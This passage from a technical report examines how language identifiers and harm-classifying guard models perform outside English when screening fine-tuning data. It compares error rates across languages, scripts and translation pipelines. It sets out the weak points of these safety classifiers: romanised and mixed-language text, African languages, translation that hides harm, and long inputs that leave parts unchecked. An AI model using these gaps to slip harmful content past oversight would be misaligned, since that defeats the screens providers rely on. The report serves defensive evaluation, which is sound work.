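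Languages with more than one established script cause the same problem. Kazakh has long been written in Arabic script, yet all four tools in that study scored zero on Kazakh in that script. GlotLID's first version listed Cherokee, but its training data lacked the Cherokee syllabary, and the tool misidentified some Cherokee text as Mandarin. Knowing that a tool lists a language is therefore of little use without knowing which scripts its developers trained it on.

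Most language identification tools fail on code-mixed text because they return only one label. Ojo and colleagues took each tool's two highest-scoring labels for sentences that mix two languages and counted how often both were right. The best result was 16%, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish, and most were close to zero. The tools found one of the two languages about half the time, and that language was often English.

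*Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenLID by returning every language that scored above 0.3. On a set made up almost entirely of mixed Turkish–English sentences, OpenLID named exactly the right languages in 2% of cases. A model that scores each language independently did so in 7%. *MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) proposes running the tool twice, hiding in the second round the words and sequences that pointed to the first language. Fine-tuning rows have a similar problem on a larger scale, because a long English system prompt before a short Swati answer will make the average over the whole row look English.

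When a language identification tool has no label for a language, it labels the text as another language, often a related one. OpenLID-v2 had no label for Francoprovençal, spoken around the western Alps, and labelled it Ligurian. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) calls Ligurian a "trash bin" language because the tool also gave that label to text that wasn't in any language.

Meister and colleagues found a likely reason why tools tend to mislabel text as small languages. With little training text, a tool's model of a language is imprecise and fits many texts moderately well. In their first version, about a third of all wrong labels named languages that made up 3.8% of the test lines.

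A tool that covers a language can still mistake it for an unrelated one. In a small test in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), GlotLID mislabelled 11 of 40 Somali texts as unrelated languages such as Wolof and Kinyarwanda. An older fastText model recognised only three of the 40. Langdetect did at least as well as GlotLID despite covering far fewer languages, so the tool with the broadest coverage is not necessarily the best for a given language.

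### What audits of web corpora found

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) shows how serious these errors are in text collections sorted by such tools. The researchers checked samples of about 100 lines from 205 single-language parts of five public web datasets. In 87 of them, less than half of the sample was usable, and 15 contained no correct sentence, although many of these failures were due to bad translations and text that was not language. In one dataset, mC4, an average of 16% of sentences per language were in the wrong language. Much of its Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of its Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Weighted by size, the share was only 2.3% because the large languages were nearly clean, so an overall accuracy figure can hide a complete failure in a small language.

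Later collections are more accurately labelled. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a filtered web corpus labelled with GlotLID, reports a check of 653 languages that found on average 93% of the text in the right language, with a median of 100%. The check left out languages the reviewers could not determine and often relied on clues such as web addresses, so the true average may be lower. Newer corpora also still contain serious errors. In HPLT 3.0, a large collection sorted with OpenLID-v2, half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script, because the tool had a label for Serbian only in Cyrillic. OpenLID-v3 has a label for Latin-script Serbian, but recognised only 31% of a sample of Serbian Twitter users and 54% of Serbian sentences from parliamentary debates.

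### Why most labels for a rare language can be wrong

As with harm labels, precision falls when a language is rare in the file. Suppose 100 of a file's 100,000 rows are in language X, and the tool recognises 95% of them but wrongly labels 0.2% of the other rows as X.

| | Labelled X | Labelled otherwise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows in X | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other rows | about 200 | about 99,700 | 99,900 |

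Only 95 of the roughly 295 rows labelled X, about a third, are in X. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for nine in ten of the labels to be right. The same arithmetic helps explain a 2020 result by Caswell and colleagues, which Fedorova and colleagues cite. A tool with a median F1 of 98% on test data produced web corpora in which the median share of correct text was 5%.

False alarms are also concentrated in certain languages, so an average rate can mislead. In a test with equal amounts of each language, GlotLID labelled 103 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, the language of Bhutan, and 91% of its Dzongkha labels were correct. When Kargaran, Imani and colleagues made Tibetan a hundred times more common, the wrong labels rose to 10,300 and the share that were correct fell to 9%.

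A team adapting a model to X has the opposite problem. If 95,000 of the 100,000 rows are in X, the same tool labels about 90,250 of them correctly and mislabels about 10 other rows as X, so the label X is almost always correct. But the remaining 4,750 rows in X get some other label, and a screen that uses those labels will check them with the wrong classifier.

### Labelling the rows of a file

Most of these tools serve people who build text collections, who can discard every doubtful sentence and lose only some data. A harm screen cannot ignore doubtful rows in the same way, because any row that nobody checks goes into training. The screen therefore needs an "unknown" group for rows whose language it cannot identify, and it must never pass that group by default. Being in the group is not evidence that a row is harmful or harmless, and many of these rows will come from honest customers working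 in small languages.

The following procedure takes account of the errors above.

1. Run the tool on each whole row, then separately on the system prompt, the request, the answer and each longer passage. The whole row gives the tool more evidence, while the passages reveal a second language. Very short passages can take the label of the rest of the row if they share its script.
2. Keep the scores of the top few languages along with the label. A narrow lead over the runner-up is a warning even when the label looks plausible.
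3. Record the script separately, by counting characters. Computers store most scripts in distinct ranges of character codes, so this step needs no trained model and works for languages the tool has never seen.
4. Compare each pair of language and script with a list of pairs on which the provider has tested the tool. Russian in Cyrillic would be on most such lists, and Russian in Latin letters on few.
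5. Put a row in the unknown group if its best score is below the threshold, if its pair is not on the list, if a longer passage has no reliable label, or if the label is a known trash bin. A row with two clearly identified languages can instead go to the classifiers for both.

On the human rights translations, a threshold of 0.5 cut GlotLID's average false alarm rate from 0.15% to 0.07% but lowered its F1 from 75.0 to 73.4. Romanised text tends to score low, so much of it will land in the unknown group, which is the right place for it because harm classifiers also struggle with such text. But a threshold cannot catch wrong labels with high scores. HPLT 3.0 also used 0.5, and its Ligurian data still contained a lot of text that wasn't Ligurian.

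Requiring two tools to agree catches some of these mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues got their lowest false alarm rates on general test sets by accepting a label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID both gave it. This rule also removed 45% of the Venetian samples, and the two tools never agreed on the Twitter data in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. A screen could treat such closely related languages as one group, provided its harm classifier works equally well in all of them.

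The labels need checking too. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend reading about 100 lines per language, and found that people who do not speak a language can often spot serious problems. Reading a sample works for checking rows labelled X, but it rarely finds rows in X that the tool missed. In the example above, there are 5 such rows among 99,700, so a random sample of 100 would include one about once in 200 tries. To measure those misses, the provider has to run rows known to be in X through the tool and count how many it labels as X.

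Asking the customer which languages a file contains would help too. On the human rights translations, the F1 of CLD3, a small Google tool, rose from 54 to 92 when the test included only languages it supports and its output was limited to those languages. But a malicious customer can lie, and a careless one may not know what is in an old chat log, so the screen should use the customer's answer to flag languages the customer didn't list, and never to rule a language out.

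## How well harm classifiers work outside English

Once a row has a language label, a harm classifier decides whether it is harmful. The best current classifiers do this almost as well in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish as in English. They make many more mistakes in Hindi and Thai, and some lose more than half their score in African languages. Developers also claim to support many more languages than their published tests cover.

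### How a guard model labels a row

Most recent harm classifiers are guard models, language models trained further to judge text instead of answering it. Alibaba's Qwen team describes one in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The guard receives a single text containing the task, the safety policy, a list of harm categories, the conversation and the required output format. It writes a short verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial, with a category such as violence or self-harm. When judging an answer, it also writes whether the answer is a refusal. Controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

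Other guards produce a number. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score for every possible next token. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard that uses only the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" as the first token of its verdict and converts them into shares that add up to 1. The guard flags the text if the share for "unsafe" reaches a threshold. For example, if "unsafe" scores 2 and "safe" scores 1, the share for "unsafe" is 0.73. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from another Alibaba team, describes a guard that starts its verdict with a token for a category of harm. The probability of that token serves as a confidence score, and each category can have its own threshold.

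A third design scores the answer token by token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a small guard of this kind with a multilingual version, which flags an answer when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. It therefore cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens, such as a bare "yes" to a harmful question.

A guard that screens fine-tuning data has to assess each answer together with its request, or it will flag refusals of harmful requests that a team included deliberately. Lenin and colleagues tested whether their guard did this, using 332 English requests, each with one harmful and one harmless answer. The first version of their English guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, so its decisions depended mostly on the request.

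The training data explains this well. Almost 98% of its harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely needed later tokens to classify them. Training a copy of the guard on paired answers and averaging its weights with the original's raised the average F1 on six English tests from 72.8 to 83.6.

### Languages claimed and languages tested

The table compares the languages that developers claim or train on with those in their published tests. The PolyGuard test covers 17 languages, and RTP-LX, a test of toxic requests, covers 40.

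| Guard | Languages claimed or trained on | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 17 for answers, 40 for requests |
| OpenGuardrails | 119 | 17 for answers, 40 for requests |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 46 | 17, requests only |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual | 17 | 17, answers only |

Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, but most of its training data is in a few of them. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of about 1.19 million examples, and 13 languages make up 94.4%, which leaves roughly 67,000 examples for the other 106. Because multilingual safety data was scarce, the team machine-translated its examples into 15 additional languages. In most of the 119 languages, the guard must therefore rely on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned from general text. The team credits that model for the guard's results in languages with little safety data.

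The training data for HaloGuard 1.0, an earlier guard that judges only requests, includes Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). But the PolyGuard test includes none of these languages.

The same comparisons include several older guards: Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI built on an English-only dataset. Their scores show how guards perform in languages they were not mainly built for.

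### The PolyGuard response test

The PolyGuard test contains 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, or 29,053 labelled answers, of which 16.6% are harmful. Most of the conversations are human-checked machine translations from English, and the rest come from real multilingual exchanges. The share of harmful answers is about the same in every language, so F1 scores can be compared between languages, which is often not true of other tests.

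The Qwen team ran most of the guards in the table below. The last column shows the average across Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai.

| Guard | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74.5 | 70.8 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
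| ShieldGemma (27B) | 53.9 | 49.9 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7B) | 77.7 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual (0.8B) | 87.1 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 81.1 |

WildGuard scores 30 points lower in Arabic than in English and Llama Guard 4 almost 20 points lower, while Qwen3Guard loses about one point. Multilingual training evidently matters more than size or age, since Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 but scores 16 points lower in Arabic. A classifier can also have a small gap between languages because it scores poorly in all of them, as ShieldGemma does.

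The last column gives averages, which leave out the most important differences. HaloGuard 2.0 averages 81.1 across those eight languages, but Lenin and colleagues report individual scores ranging from 86.2 in Swedish to 64.2 in Hindi. Qwen3Guard's scores, which average 77.0, could vary as widely. The next table gives HaloGuard 2.0's error rates in four languages.

| Language | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
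|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |

The guard misses more than one in five harmful answers in Hindi, nearly five times the English rate. At its Hindi error rates, it would catch about 8 of the 10 harmful rows in a 1,000-row file and wrongly flag about 127 harmless ones. A provider who saw only the average miss rate over all 17 languages, 7.5%, would not know how poorly the guard performs in Hindi.

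Even these figures probably overstate how well the guard works. Lenin and colleagues collected its failures on the PolyGuard test, generated new training examples from them and repeated the test. The average miss rate fell from 31.7% to 7.5%. The examples were new, but they targeted weaknesses found in the same test, so the guard may do worse on other text. The Hindi miss rate is high even with this targeted training.

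Other teams have repeated parts of the comparison. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports averages within three points of the Qwen team's for Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, and 79.2 for its own 8B model. Results agree less closely for guards that take a written policy as input. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 74.8 in that comparison. Shieldstral's developers measured 80.0 for it on a slightly different version of the test, and 78.3 for Shieldstral, another recent guard. The smaller ShieldGemma scored 46.8, 41.0 and 31.8 in three teams' tests. Differences in the policy text may explain much of this, so providers that use such a guard have to test it with their own policy.

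The highest published score deserves little weight. Wang and Li report an average of 97.2 for OpenGuardrails, which scored lowest in English and almost 20 points above Qwen3Guard on average. They do not say what data they trained the guard on, and the Qwen3Guard scores in their RTP-LX table differ from those in the Qwen team's own report. Without knowing whether the training data overlapped with the test, a provider cannot tell how well the guard would perform on new text.

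### Requests in South and South-East Asian languages

Hindi and Thai also stand out when a guard judges requests, but false alarms are the larger problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives error rates on the PolyGuard requests for two versions of the guard, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Language | False alarms, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
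| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The smaller guard flags about two-thirds of the harmless requests in Hindi and Thai. A customer's ordinary training data would probably set off fewer false alarms, because safety tests contain many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A screen that worked this way would still routinely block harmless Hindi files. The larger guard raises fewer false alarms in both languages but misses more harmful requests, so its F1 improves by less than two points in each.

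The RTP-LX test covers a different kind of harm, mainly insults, slurs and attacks on people's identity. On this test, WildGuard's F1 falls from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode scores 92.1 in English and averages 83.9 over 30 languages that the Qwen team does not list separately. Loose mode, which lets controversial text through, lowers these scores to 74.8 and 43.9. It therefore reduces detection far more in those 30 languages than in English, and a provider that tuned this setting on English alone would not notice the larger drop.

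Indonesian is the only South-East Asian language with its own score on RTP-LX. Qwen3Guard scores 75.3 in Indonesian, its lowest among the ten languages listed, compared with 91.9 in Russian and 91.3 in Japanese. Yet its training data contains slightly more Indonesian than Russian or Japanese. PolyGuard-Qwen's lowest listed score is also in Indonesian, at 74.6, so the labels or the mix of texts in the Indonesian part of the test may partly explain the low scores.

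These results cover one South Asian and two South-East Asian languages, all with large amounts of digital text, so they are a poor basis for predicting a harm classifier's error rates in Khmer, Burmese or Nepali.

### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models in ten African languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. It started from questions that 155 health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote to provoke harmful answers. One question is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

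The team built the test in four steps:

1. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question on how an assistant should respond in that country and setting.
2. Two other language models wrote conversations of three to five turns, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them.
3. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into the African languages.
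4. An automatic quality score removed poor translations. Native speakers of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa each checked 20 examples to set the cut-off.

The guards then had to find the conversations that broke the rules. The table gives their F1 when the conversation and the rules are both in English, when only the conversation is translated, and when both are translated. The last two rows show general-purpose language models.

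| Model | All English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
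| DeepSeek 3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

A provider would normally keep its policy in English, so the middle column is closest to how a harm screen would run. Qwen3Guard loses more than half of its score there, although its score hardly drops between English and Arabic on the PolyGuard test. Abdullahi and colleagues note that developers had not explicitly trained the multilingual guards on African languages. Good results in the languages a guard supports well are therefore weak evidence of how it performs in others.

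Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard score low even in English because they apply fixed categories of harm, while the test is whether a conversation broke rules written for one particular question. If half of the conversations break the rules, as the paired design suggests, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67. PolyGuard scores below that in all three settings, so its steady scores do not show that it works well in African languages.

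The best results come from models that can apply written rules. With English rules, Llama 3.3 scored 87.6 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 84.9, both more than ten points below their English results. Translating the rules as well lowered the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score by almost 30 points but improved the results of DynaGuard, which also takes written rules, so a provider should test both English and translated rules.

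Error rates also differed by language. When everything was translated, the models Abdullahi and colleagues examined misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Luganda and Nyanja figures are based on few examples, since only 74 and 39 conversations passed the quality check. The check also removed the worst translations, so the remaining text may be easier to judge than what people write. Language models generated the conversations, which therefore still differ from real messages.

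### Romanised and mixed-language text

A guard's score for Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, does not carry over to Hindi in Latin letters. The HaloGuard 1.0 team told its translation models to write Hindi only in Devanagari, so the guard saw almost no romanised Hindi from these translations, although many people type the language that way.

Code-mixed text has a similar gap. Every translated record in HaloGuard 1.0's training data is in a single language, and its developers say this leaves mixtures such as Hindi–English and Tagalog–English only partly covered. Lenin and colleagues say the same of HaloGuard 2.0. The YuFeng-XGuard team included mixed-language text in the explanations that the guard learns to write, which is different from training it to judge messages that people wrote in two languages.

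Romanisation may also shift a guard's errors from false alarms to missed harm. A guard that treats Devanagari as a sign of harm will raise false alarms on ordinary Hindi, but romanised Hindi lacks that sign. If the guard also fails to recognise the words, it may pass harmful rows that it would have flagged in Devanagari. This is an inference from guards' errors in native scripts, and a provider can check it by scoring the same labelled rows in both forms. People should write the romanised versions, as in tests of language identification.

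### Why guards do worse in some languages

One cause of false positives outside English is that classifiers can learn to associate non-Latin script with harm. An early design of HaloGuard 1.0 added translations only of harmful requests to its training data, so almost all the non-Latin text in that data was harmful. As a result, the classifier gave near-certain harm scores to harmless sentences such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

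The developers responded by translating a harmless counterpart along with each harmful request. They say this only partly fixed the problem, and that the guard's main remaining error is flagging text because of its script. Their results suggest that script can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller guard's false alarm rates in Arabic (22.9%) and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (22.5% on average) are almost the same as in English (22.1%). Something specific to Hindi and Thai must add to the problem.

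The quantity of safety data does not explain why the guard does so much worse in Hindi than in Swedish. *HaloGuard 1.0* points to the small share of harmful text in the training data for the Indian and South-East Asian languages, but that share is 28.7% for the Indian languages and 30.1% for the South-East Asian ones, slightly higher than the 26.7% for European languages, where the guard does best. The total number of examples is also similar, at between 16,000 and 18,000 each for Hindi, Thai and Swedish if each group's text is spread evenly over its languages.

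The underlying model may matter more than the safety examples used to train the classifier. A classifier learns a language from general pretraining text, and a few thousand safety examples cannot replace that text. YuFeng-XGuard's early results were weaker in the Slavic, Uralic, Afro-Asiatic and Austronesian language families, which include Russian, Finnish, Arabic and Indonesian. Some of these languages have a lot of digital text, so the amount of text is only a rough guide to how well a classifier will work in a language.

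**Word-splitting** can further reduce a classifier's accuracy outside English. A model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps frequent words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. Many tokenisers fall back on bytes, the units computers use to store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari, Thai or the Ethiopic script of Amharic takes three. The Hindi greeting "namaste" has six characters in Devanagari and takes 18 bytes, compared with five for "hello". If the tokeniser has learned few longer pieces for a script, the model has to assemble each word from fragments that have no meaning on their own.

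Text that splits into more tokens also uses up more of a guard model's input limit. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and checks longer answers in two windows, one at the start and one at the end. A row that splits into three times as many tokens reaches that limit after a third of the text, and the middle of a long answer may go unchecked. This effect is hard to separate from the others because languages whose text splits into many tokens often have little training text too.

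Translating training data introduces errors. HaloGuard 1.0 reports that a translation model's refusal, written in Swahili, was included in the data as a harmless example, and that more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output degenerated into repetition. Translation models also typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful requests in each language, and more in low-resource languages, so the data lacked harmful examples in languages where they were already scarce.

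In a trial with Amharic, a model that checked whether translations had kept their meaning rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that a manual review found accurate. The team switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, and relied on filters for refusals and repetition instead. These filters cannot detect a fluent translation that has turned a harmful request into a harmless one.

Translation also tends to turn slang into polite, standard prose. The HaloGuard 1.0 team tried to prevent this by having the translation model identify a message's tone before translating it. But even well-translated English insults don't teach a guard the insults that people use in another language. Translated data leaves out expressions like the Cantonese term for wrist-cutting that one of Microsoft's customers had to add to a blocklist.

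Classifiers also differ in how they define harm. The Qwen team tested classifiers on its own set of Chinese requests about politically sensitive topics, which its policy defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 19.8 on this set and 70.3 on Chinese translations of general safety requests. Qwen3Guard-8B, which was trained on the team's policy, scored 88.6 and 88.0 respectively in strict mode. Both sets are in Chinese, so much of the gap between Llama Guard 3's scores must come from the subject and the definition of harm. Training on more Chinese text alone would not fix that part of the gap, and a provider with a different policy might not want to fix it.

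### What the tests leave out

The PolyGuard test and much of the training data consist of translations from English. PolyGuard-Qwen and the multilingual HaloGuard 2.0 were also trained on PolyGuardMix, which comes from the same team as the test but shares no conversations with it. Guards trained and tested on similar translations may score higher than they would on messages people wrote in their own language.

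Most of the tested languages are well resourced. Ten of PolyGuard's 17 languages are European languages other than English, one is from South Asia, one is from South-East Asia and none are from sub-Saharan Africa. Its average score therefore mainly measures how a guard performs in languages where providers have the least reason to worry.

Some of the labels are also wrong. The HaloGuard 1.0 team reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors in English and judged that the test label was wrong in 51.5% of them. The team was judging its own product by its own policy, so the true share may be lower. Wrong labels make all absolute error rates uncertain, but they matter less for comparing languages on the PolyGuard test, because most of the conversations are the same in each language. The gap between Hindi and English is too large for wrong labels to explain, unless translation changed the meaning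 of many Hindi answers.

Finally, these tests use chat messages, not training files. A fine-tuning row may contain a long system prompt, a pasted document or a table, and harmful rows usually make up a much smaller share of a file than the 16.6% in the PolyGuard test. The labels also record whether a text is harmful to read or breaks a rule, not what a model would learn from it. To estimate how well a guard would screen training data, a provider has to run it on labelled rows from real files, with enough harmful examples in each language and script to measure the miss rate. With 20 harmful rows in a language, one missed row changes the measured rate by five percentage points.

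## Extending a screen to a language it handles badly

A provider whose harm classifier works badly in a language can translate the rows into English, use a classifier trained on related languages, train one on the language itself, or give the rows to a model that reasons about them. Translation is the best first choice where a good translation system exists, because it needs no labelled data and lets the provider use its strongest classifier, but it helps least in the languages with the least text. Most published results come from machine-translated tests, so the provider needs native speakers to label some rows and check the result, whichever remedy it chooses.

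### Translating rows into English

One approach is to translate each row's request and answer into English and score the result with an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared this with classifying the original text directly in 17 languages, including Amharic, Kannada and Telugu. The test texts were human-written comments and posts that people had labelled for toxicity. The researchers measured the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

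Sixteen of the languages had direct classifiers trained on text that differed from the test text, which is the usual situation for a provider. The best translation pipeline beat the best of these classifiers in 13 languages. Where a direct classifier had been trained on the same kind of text as the test, translation did better in only three of seven languages. Picking the best of many combinations after seeing the results favours translation somewhat, but translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages with one fixed classifier.

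The advantage grew with the amount of web text in a language and with the quality of the translations. Translation may therefore widen the gap between well-resourced languages and the rest.

Chat models often refuse to translate harmful text, so Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) used Google Translate to build the Arabic guard in *FanarGuard*. Meta's researchers instead trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation examples, which lowered its refusal rate in every language. The retrained model also improved toxicity detection in 11 of 17 languages, mostly the larger ones.

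The price of translation is modest. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) projects that translating about 23,000 test items with GPT-5-mini would cost $97, or roughly $4 per 1,000 items.

### How translation hides or invents harm

Translation can remove toxic content from a text or add new toxic content. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, concentrates on added toxicity because users find it more troubling. For a harm screen, removed toxicity is usually worse, because the screen then misses the harmful row and it goes into training. A translation system tuned for ordinary users may therefore be designed to prevent the error that matters less for screening.

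Al Sahili and colleagues translated 1,213 safety prompts from English into 11 languages and had a model label every version separately. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless after translation, ranging from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian. Much of this is probably the model's own inconsistency. Its labels matched the datasets' labels on 88.7% of the English prompts and on 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, so translation may have changed only a few per cent of the labels. The model kept the same label for 99.2% of plainly harmful requests and for 90.2% of a set of deliberately borderline prompts.

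Those 11 languages all have plenty of digital text, and a screen translates in the opposite direction. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied a closer case. They translated chatbot answers from four lower-resource languages into English and compared the harm labels before and after translation. The two labels agreed on 72.4% to 94.7% of the answers. When they added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels agreed on 60.3% to 85.5%.

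At the lower end of the first range, more than a quarter of the answers got a different label depending on whether the model read the original or the translation. The comparison does not show which label was right, because the model may have misread the original, the translation may have been wrong, or the answer itself may have been garbled.

One mistranslated word can change the meaning of a text. When Fatehkia and colleagues had people check more than 200 translations into Arabic, the average rating was 4.49 out of 5, but one translation had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". Harm that depends on context is even harder to preserve in translation, as *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) notes for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

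Some translations fail. Al Sahili and colleagues had to redo 978 of 6,820 translations of chat records and adversarial prompts, and four still failed after several attempts. Across their whole collection, 1.2% of the items that had passed the format checks were still in English. Similarly, a harm screen that translates into English can leave a row in Igbo, and the English classifier then gives it a meaningless score. Language identification on the output catches many of these cases. A row that the translator refuses or returns unchanged belongs in the unknown group.

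Translation errors add to the classifier's own. If translation hides the harm in 7% of harmful rows and the English classifier misses 5% of the rest, the screen misses 1 − 0.93 × 0.95, or about 12%, of harmful rows. A provider can catch some of these by also classifying the original text and flagging a row if either version looks harmful, though this also raises more false alarms.

### Training on a few large languages

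A multilingual classifier can work in languages for which it had no safety examples, because the underlying model represents related languages similarly. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used this similarity to build a classifier for 100 languages from training data in 13. They started from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in 100 languages, which turns text into vectors (lists of numbers).

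1. They translated a set of safety prompts into all 100 languages and ran each sentence through XLM-R. For each language L, they averaged the vectors h over the T tokens of each sentence, then over all N sentences:

   v_L = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ hᵢₜ

2. They sorted the 100 language vectors into eight groups with k-means, a method that puts each vector in the group whose average is nearest. Languages with related grammar, vocabulary or script tend to end up together.
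3. From each group they chose one or two languages with plenty of text. The 13 are English, Spanish, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.
4. They machine-translated an English dataset of about 30,000 labelled examples into the other 12 languages.
5. They added a layer to XLM-R that turns its output into a score for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and trained the encoder and the new layer together.

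They then tested the classifier on 11 languages not among the 13. The table shows results in English and six of these languages for the larger version, which has about 560 million parameters. StrongREJECT contains only harmful requests, so the classifier's miss rate on it can be calculated from the published F1.

| Language | Average F1, six tests | Miss rate, StrongREJECT | F1, JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
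| English (trained) | 86.3 | 7.0% | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 3.8% | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 8.3% | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 10.9% | 72.7 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 16.0% | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 11.8% | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 14.4% | 74.4 |

The averages barely fall in the new languages, but the other columns show weaker results. In Hausa, the classifier misses more than twice as many harmful requests as in English. In Thai, its score on JBB-Behaviors is only two points above the 66.7 that a classifier would get by flagging everything, since the benchmark has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

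Transfer worked about as well as training on the language itself, at least with translated data. A model trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese and 86.1 in Sindhi, while models trained directly on those languages scored 84.7 and 85.6. The grouping also seems to matter. Across six languages in the Indian group, training on Hindi gave an average of 86.3, compared with 82.7 for training on Chinese. In the East and South-East Asian group, training on Chinese gave a higher average than training on Hindi, but by less than a point. In both groups, training on the two languages together gave better results than training on either alone. Bansal and Mishra's main results include no comparison with 13 languages chosen at random, so it is uncertain whether the grouping helps more than simply having more languages.

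CREST runs more than ten times as fast as large guards, according to its developers, but only the smaller version is publicly available. Its training and main test data are machine-translated, and it did less well on text collected in its original language. On IndicSafe, whose labels reflect Indian norms, the larger version scored 81.8 on the original text and 84.9 on an English translation. PolyGuard-Qwen, a larger guard, scored 91.4 on that translation. For these languages, translating the text and using a stronger guard was clearly better than relying on CREST's transfer across languages.

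### Training on the language and its culture

Training data originally written in the language should help most with harms that translated English examples leave out, such as caste abuse. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on ten South Asian languages and English, with about 25,000 examples per language. But most of the data is translated. The general examples and the jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) were translated from English, and the culturally adapted examples from Hindi.

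The team compared three training mixes, using each to train one model for all 11 languages and a separate model for each language. The table gives averages of the detailed results. F1 here is a weighted average of the scores for harmful and harmless text, so it is not comparable with the other F1 figures in this section.

| Training data | Requests, joint model | Requests, separate models | Answers, joint model | Answers, separate models |
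|---|---|---|---|---|
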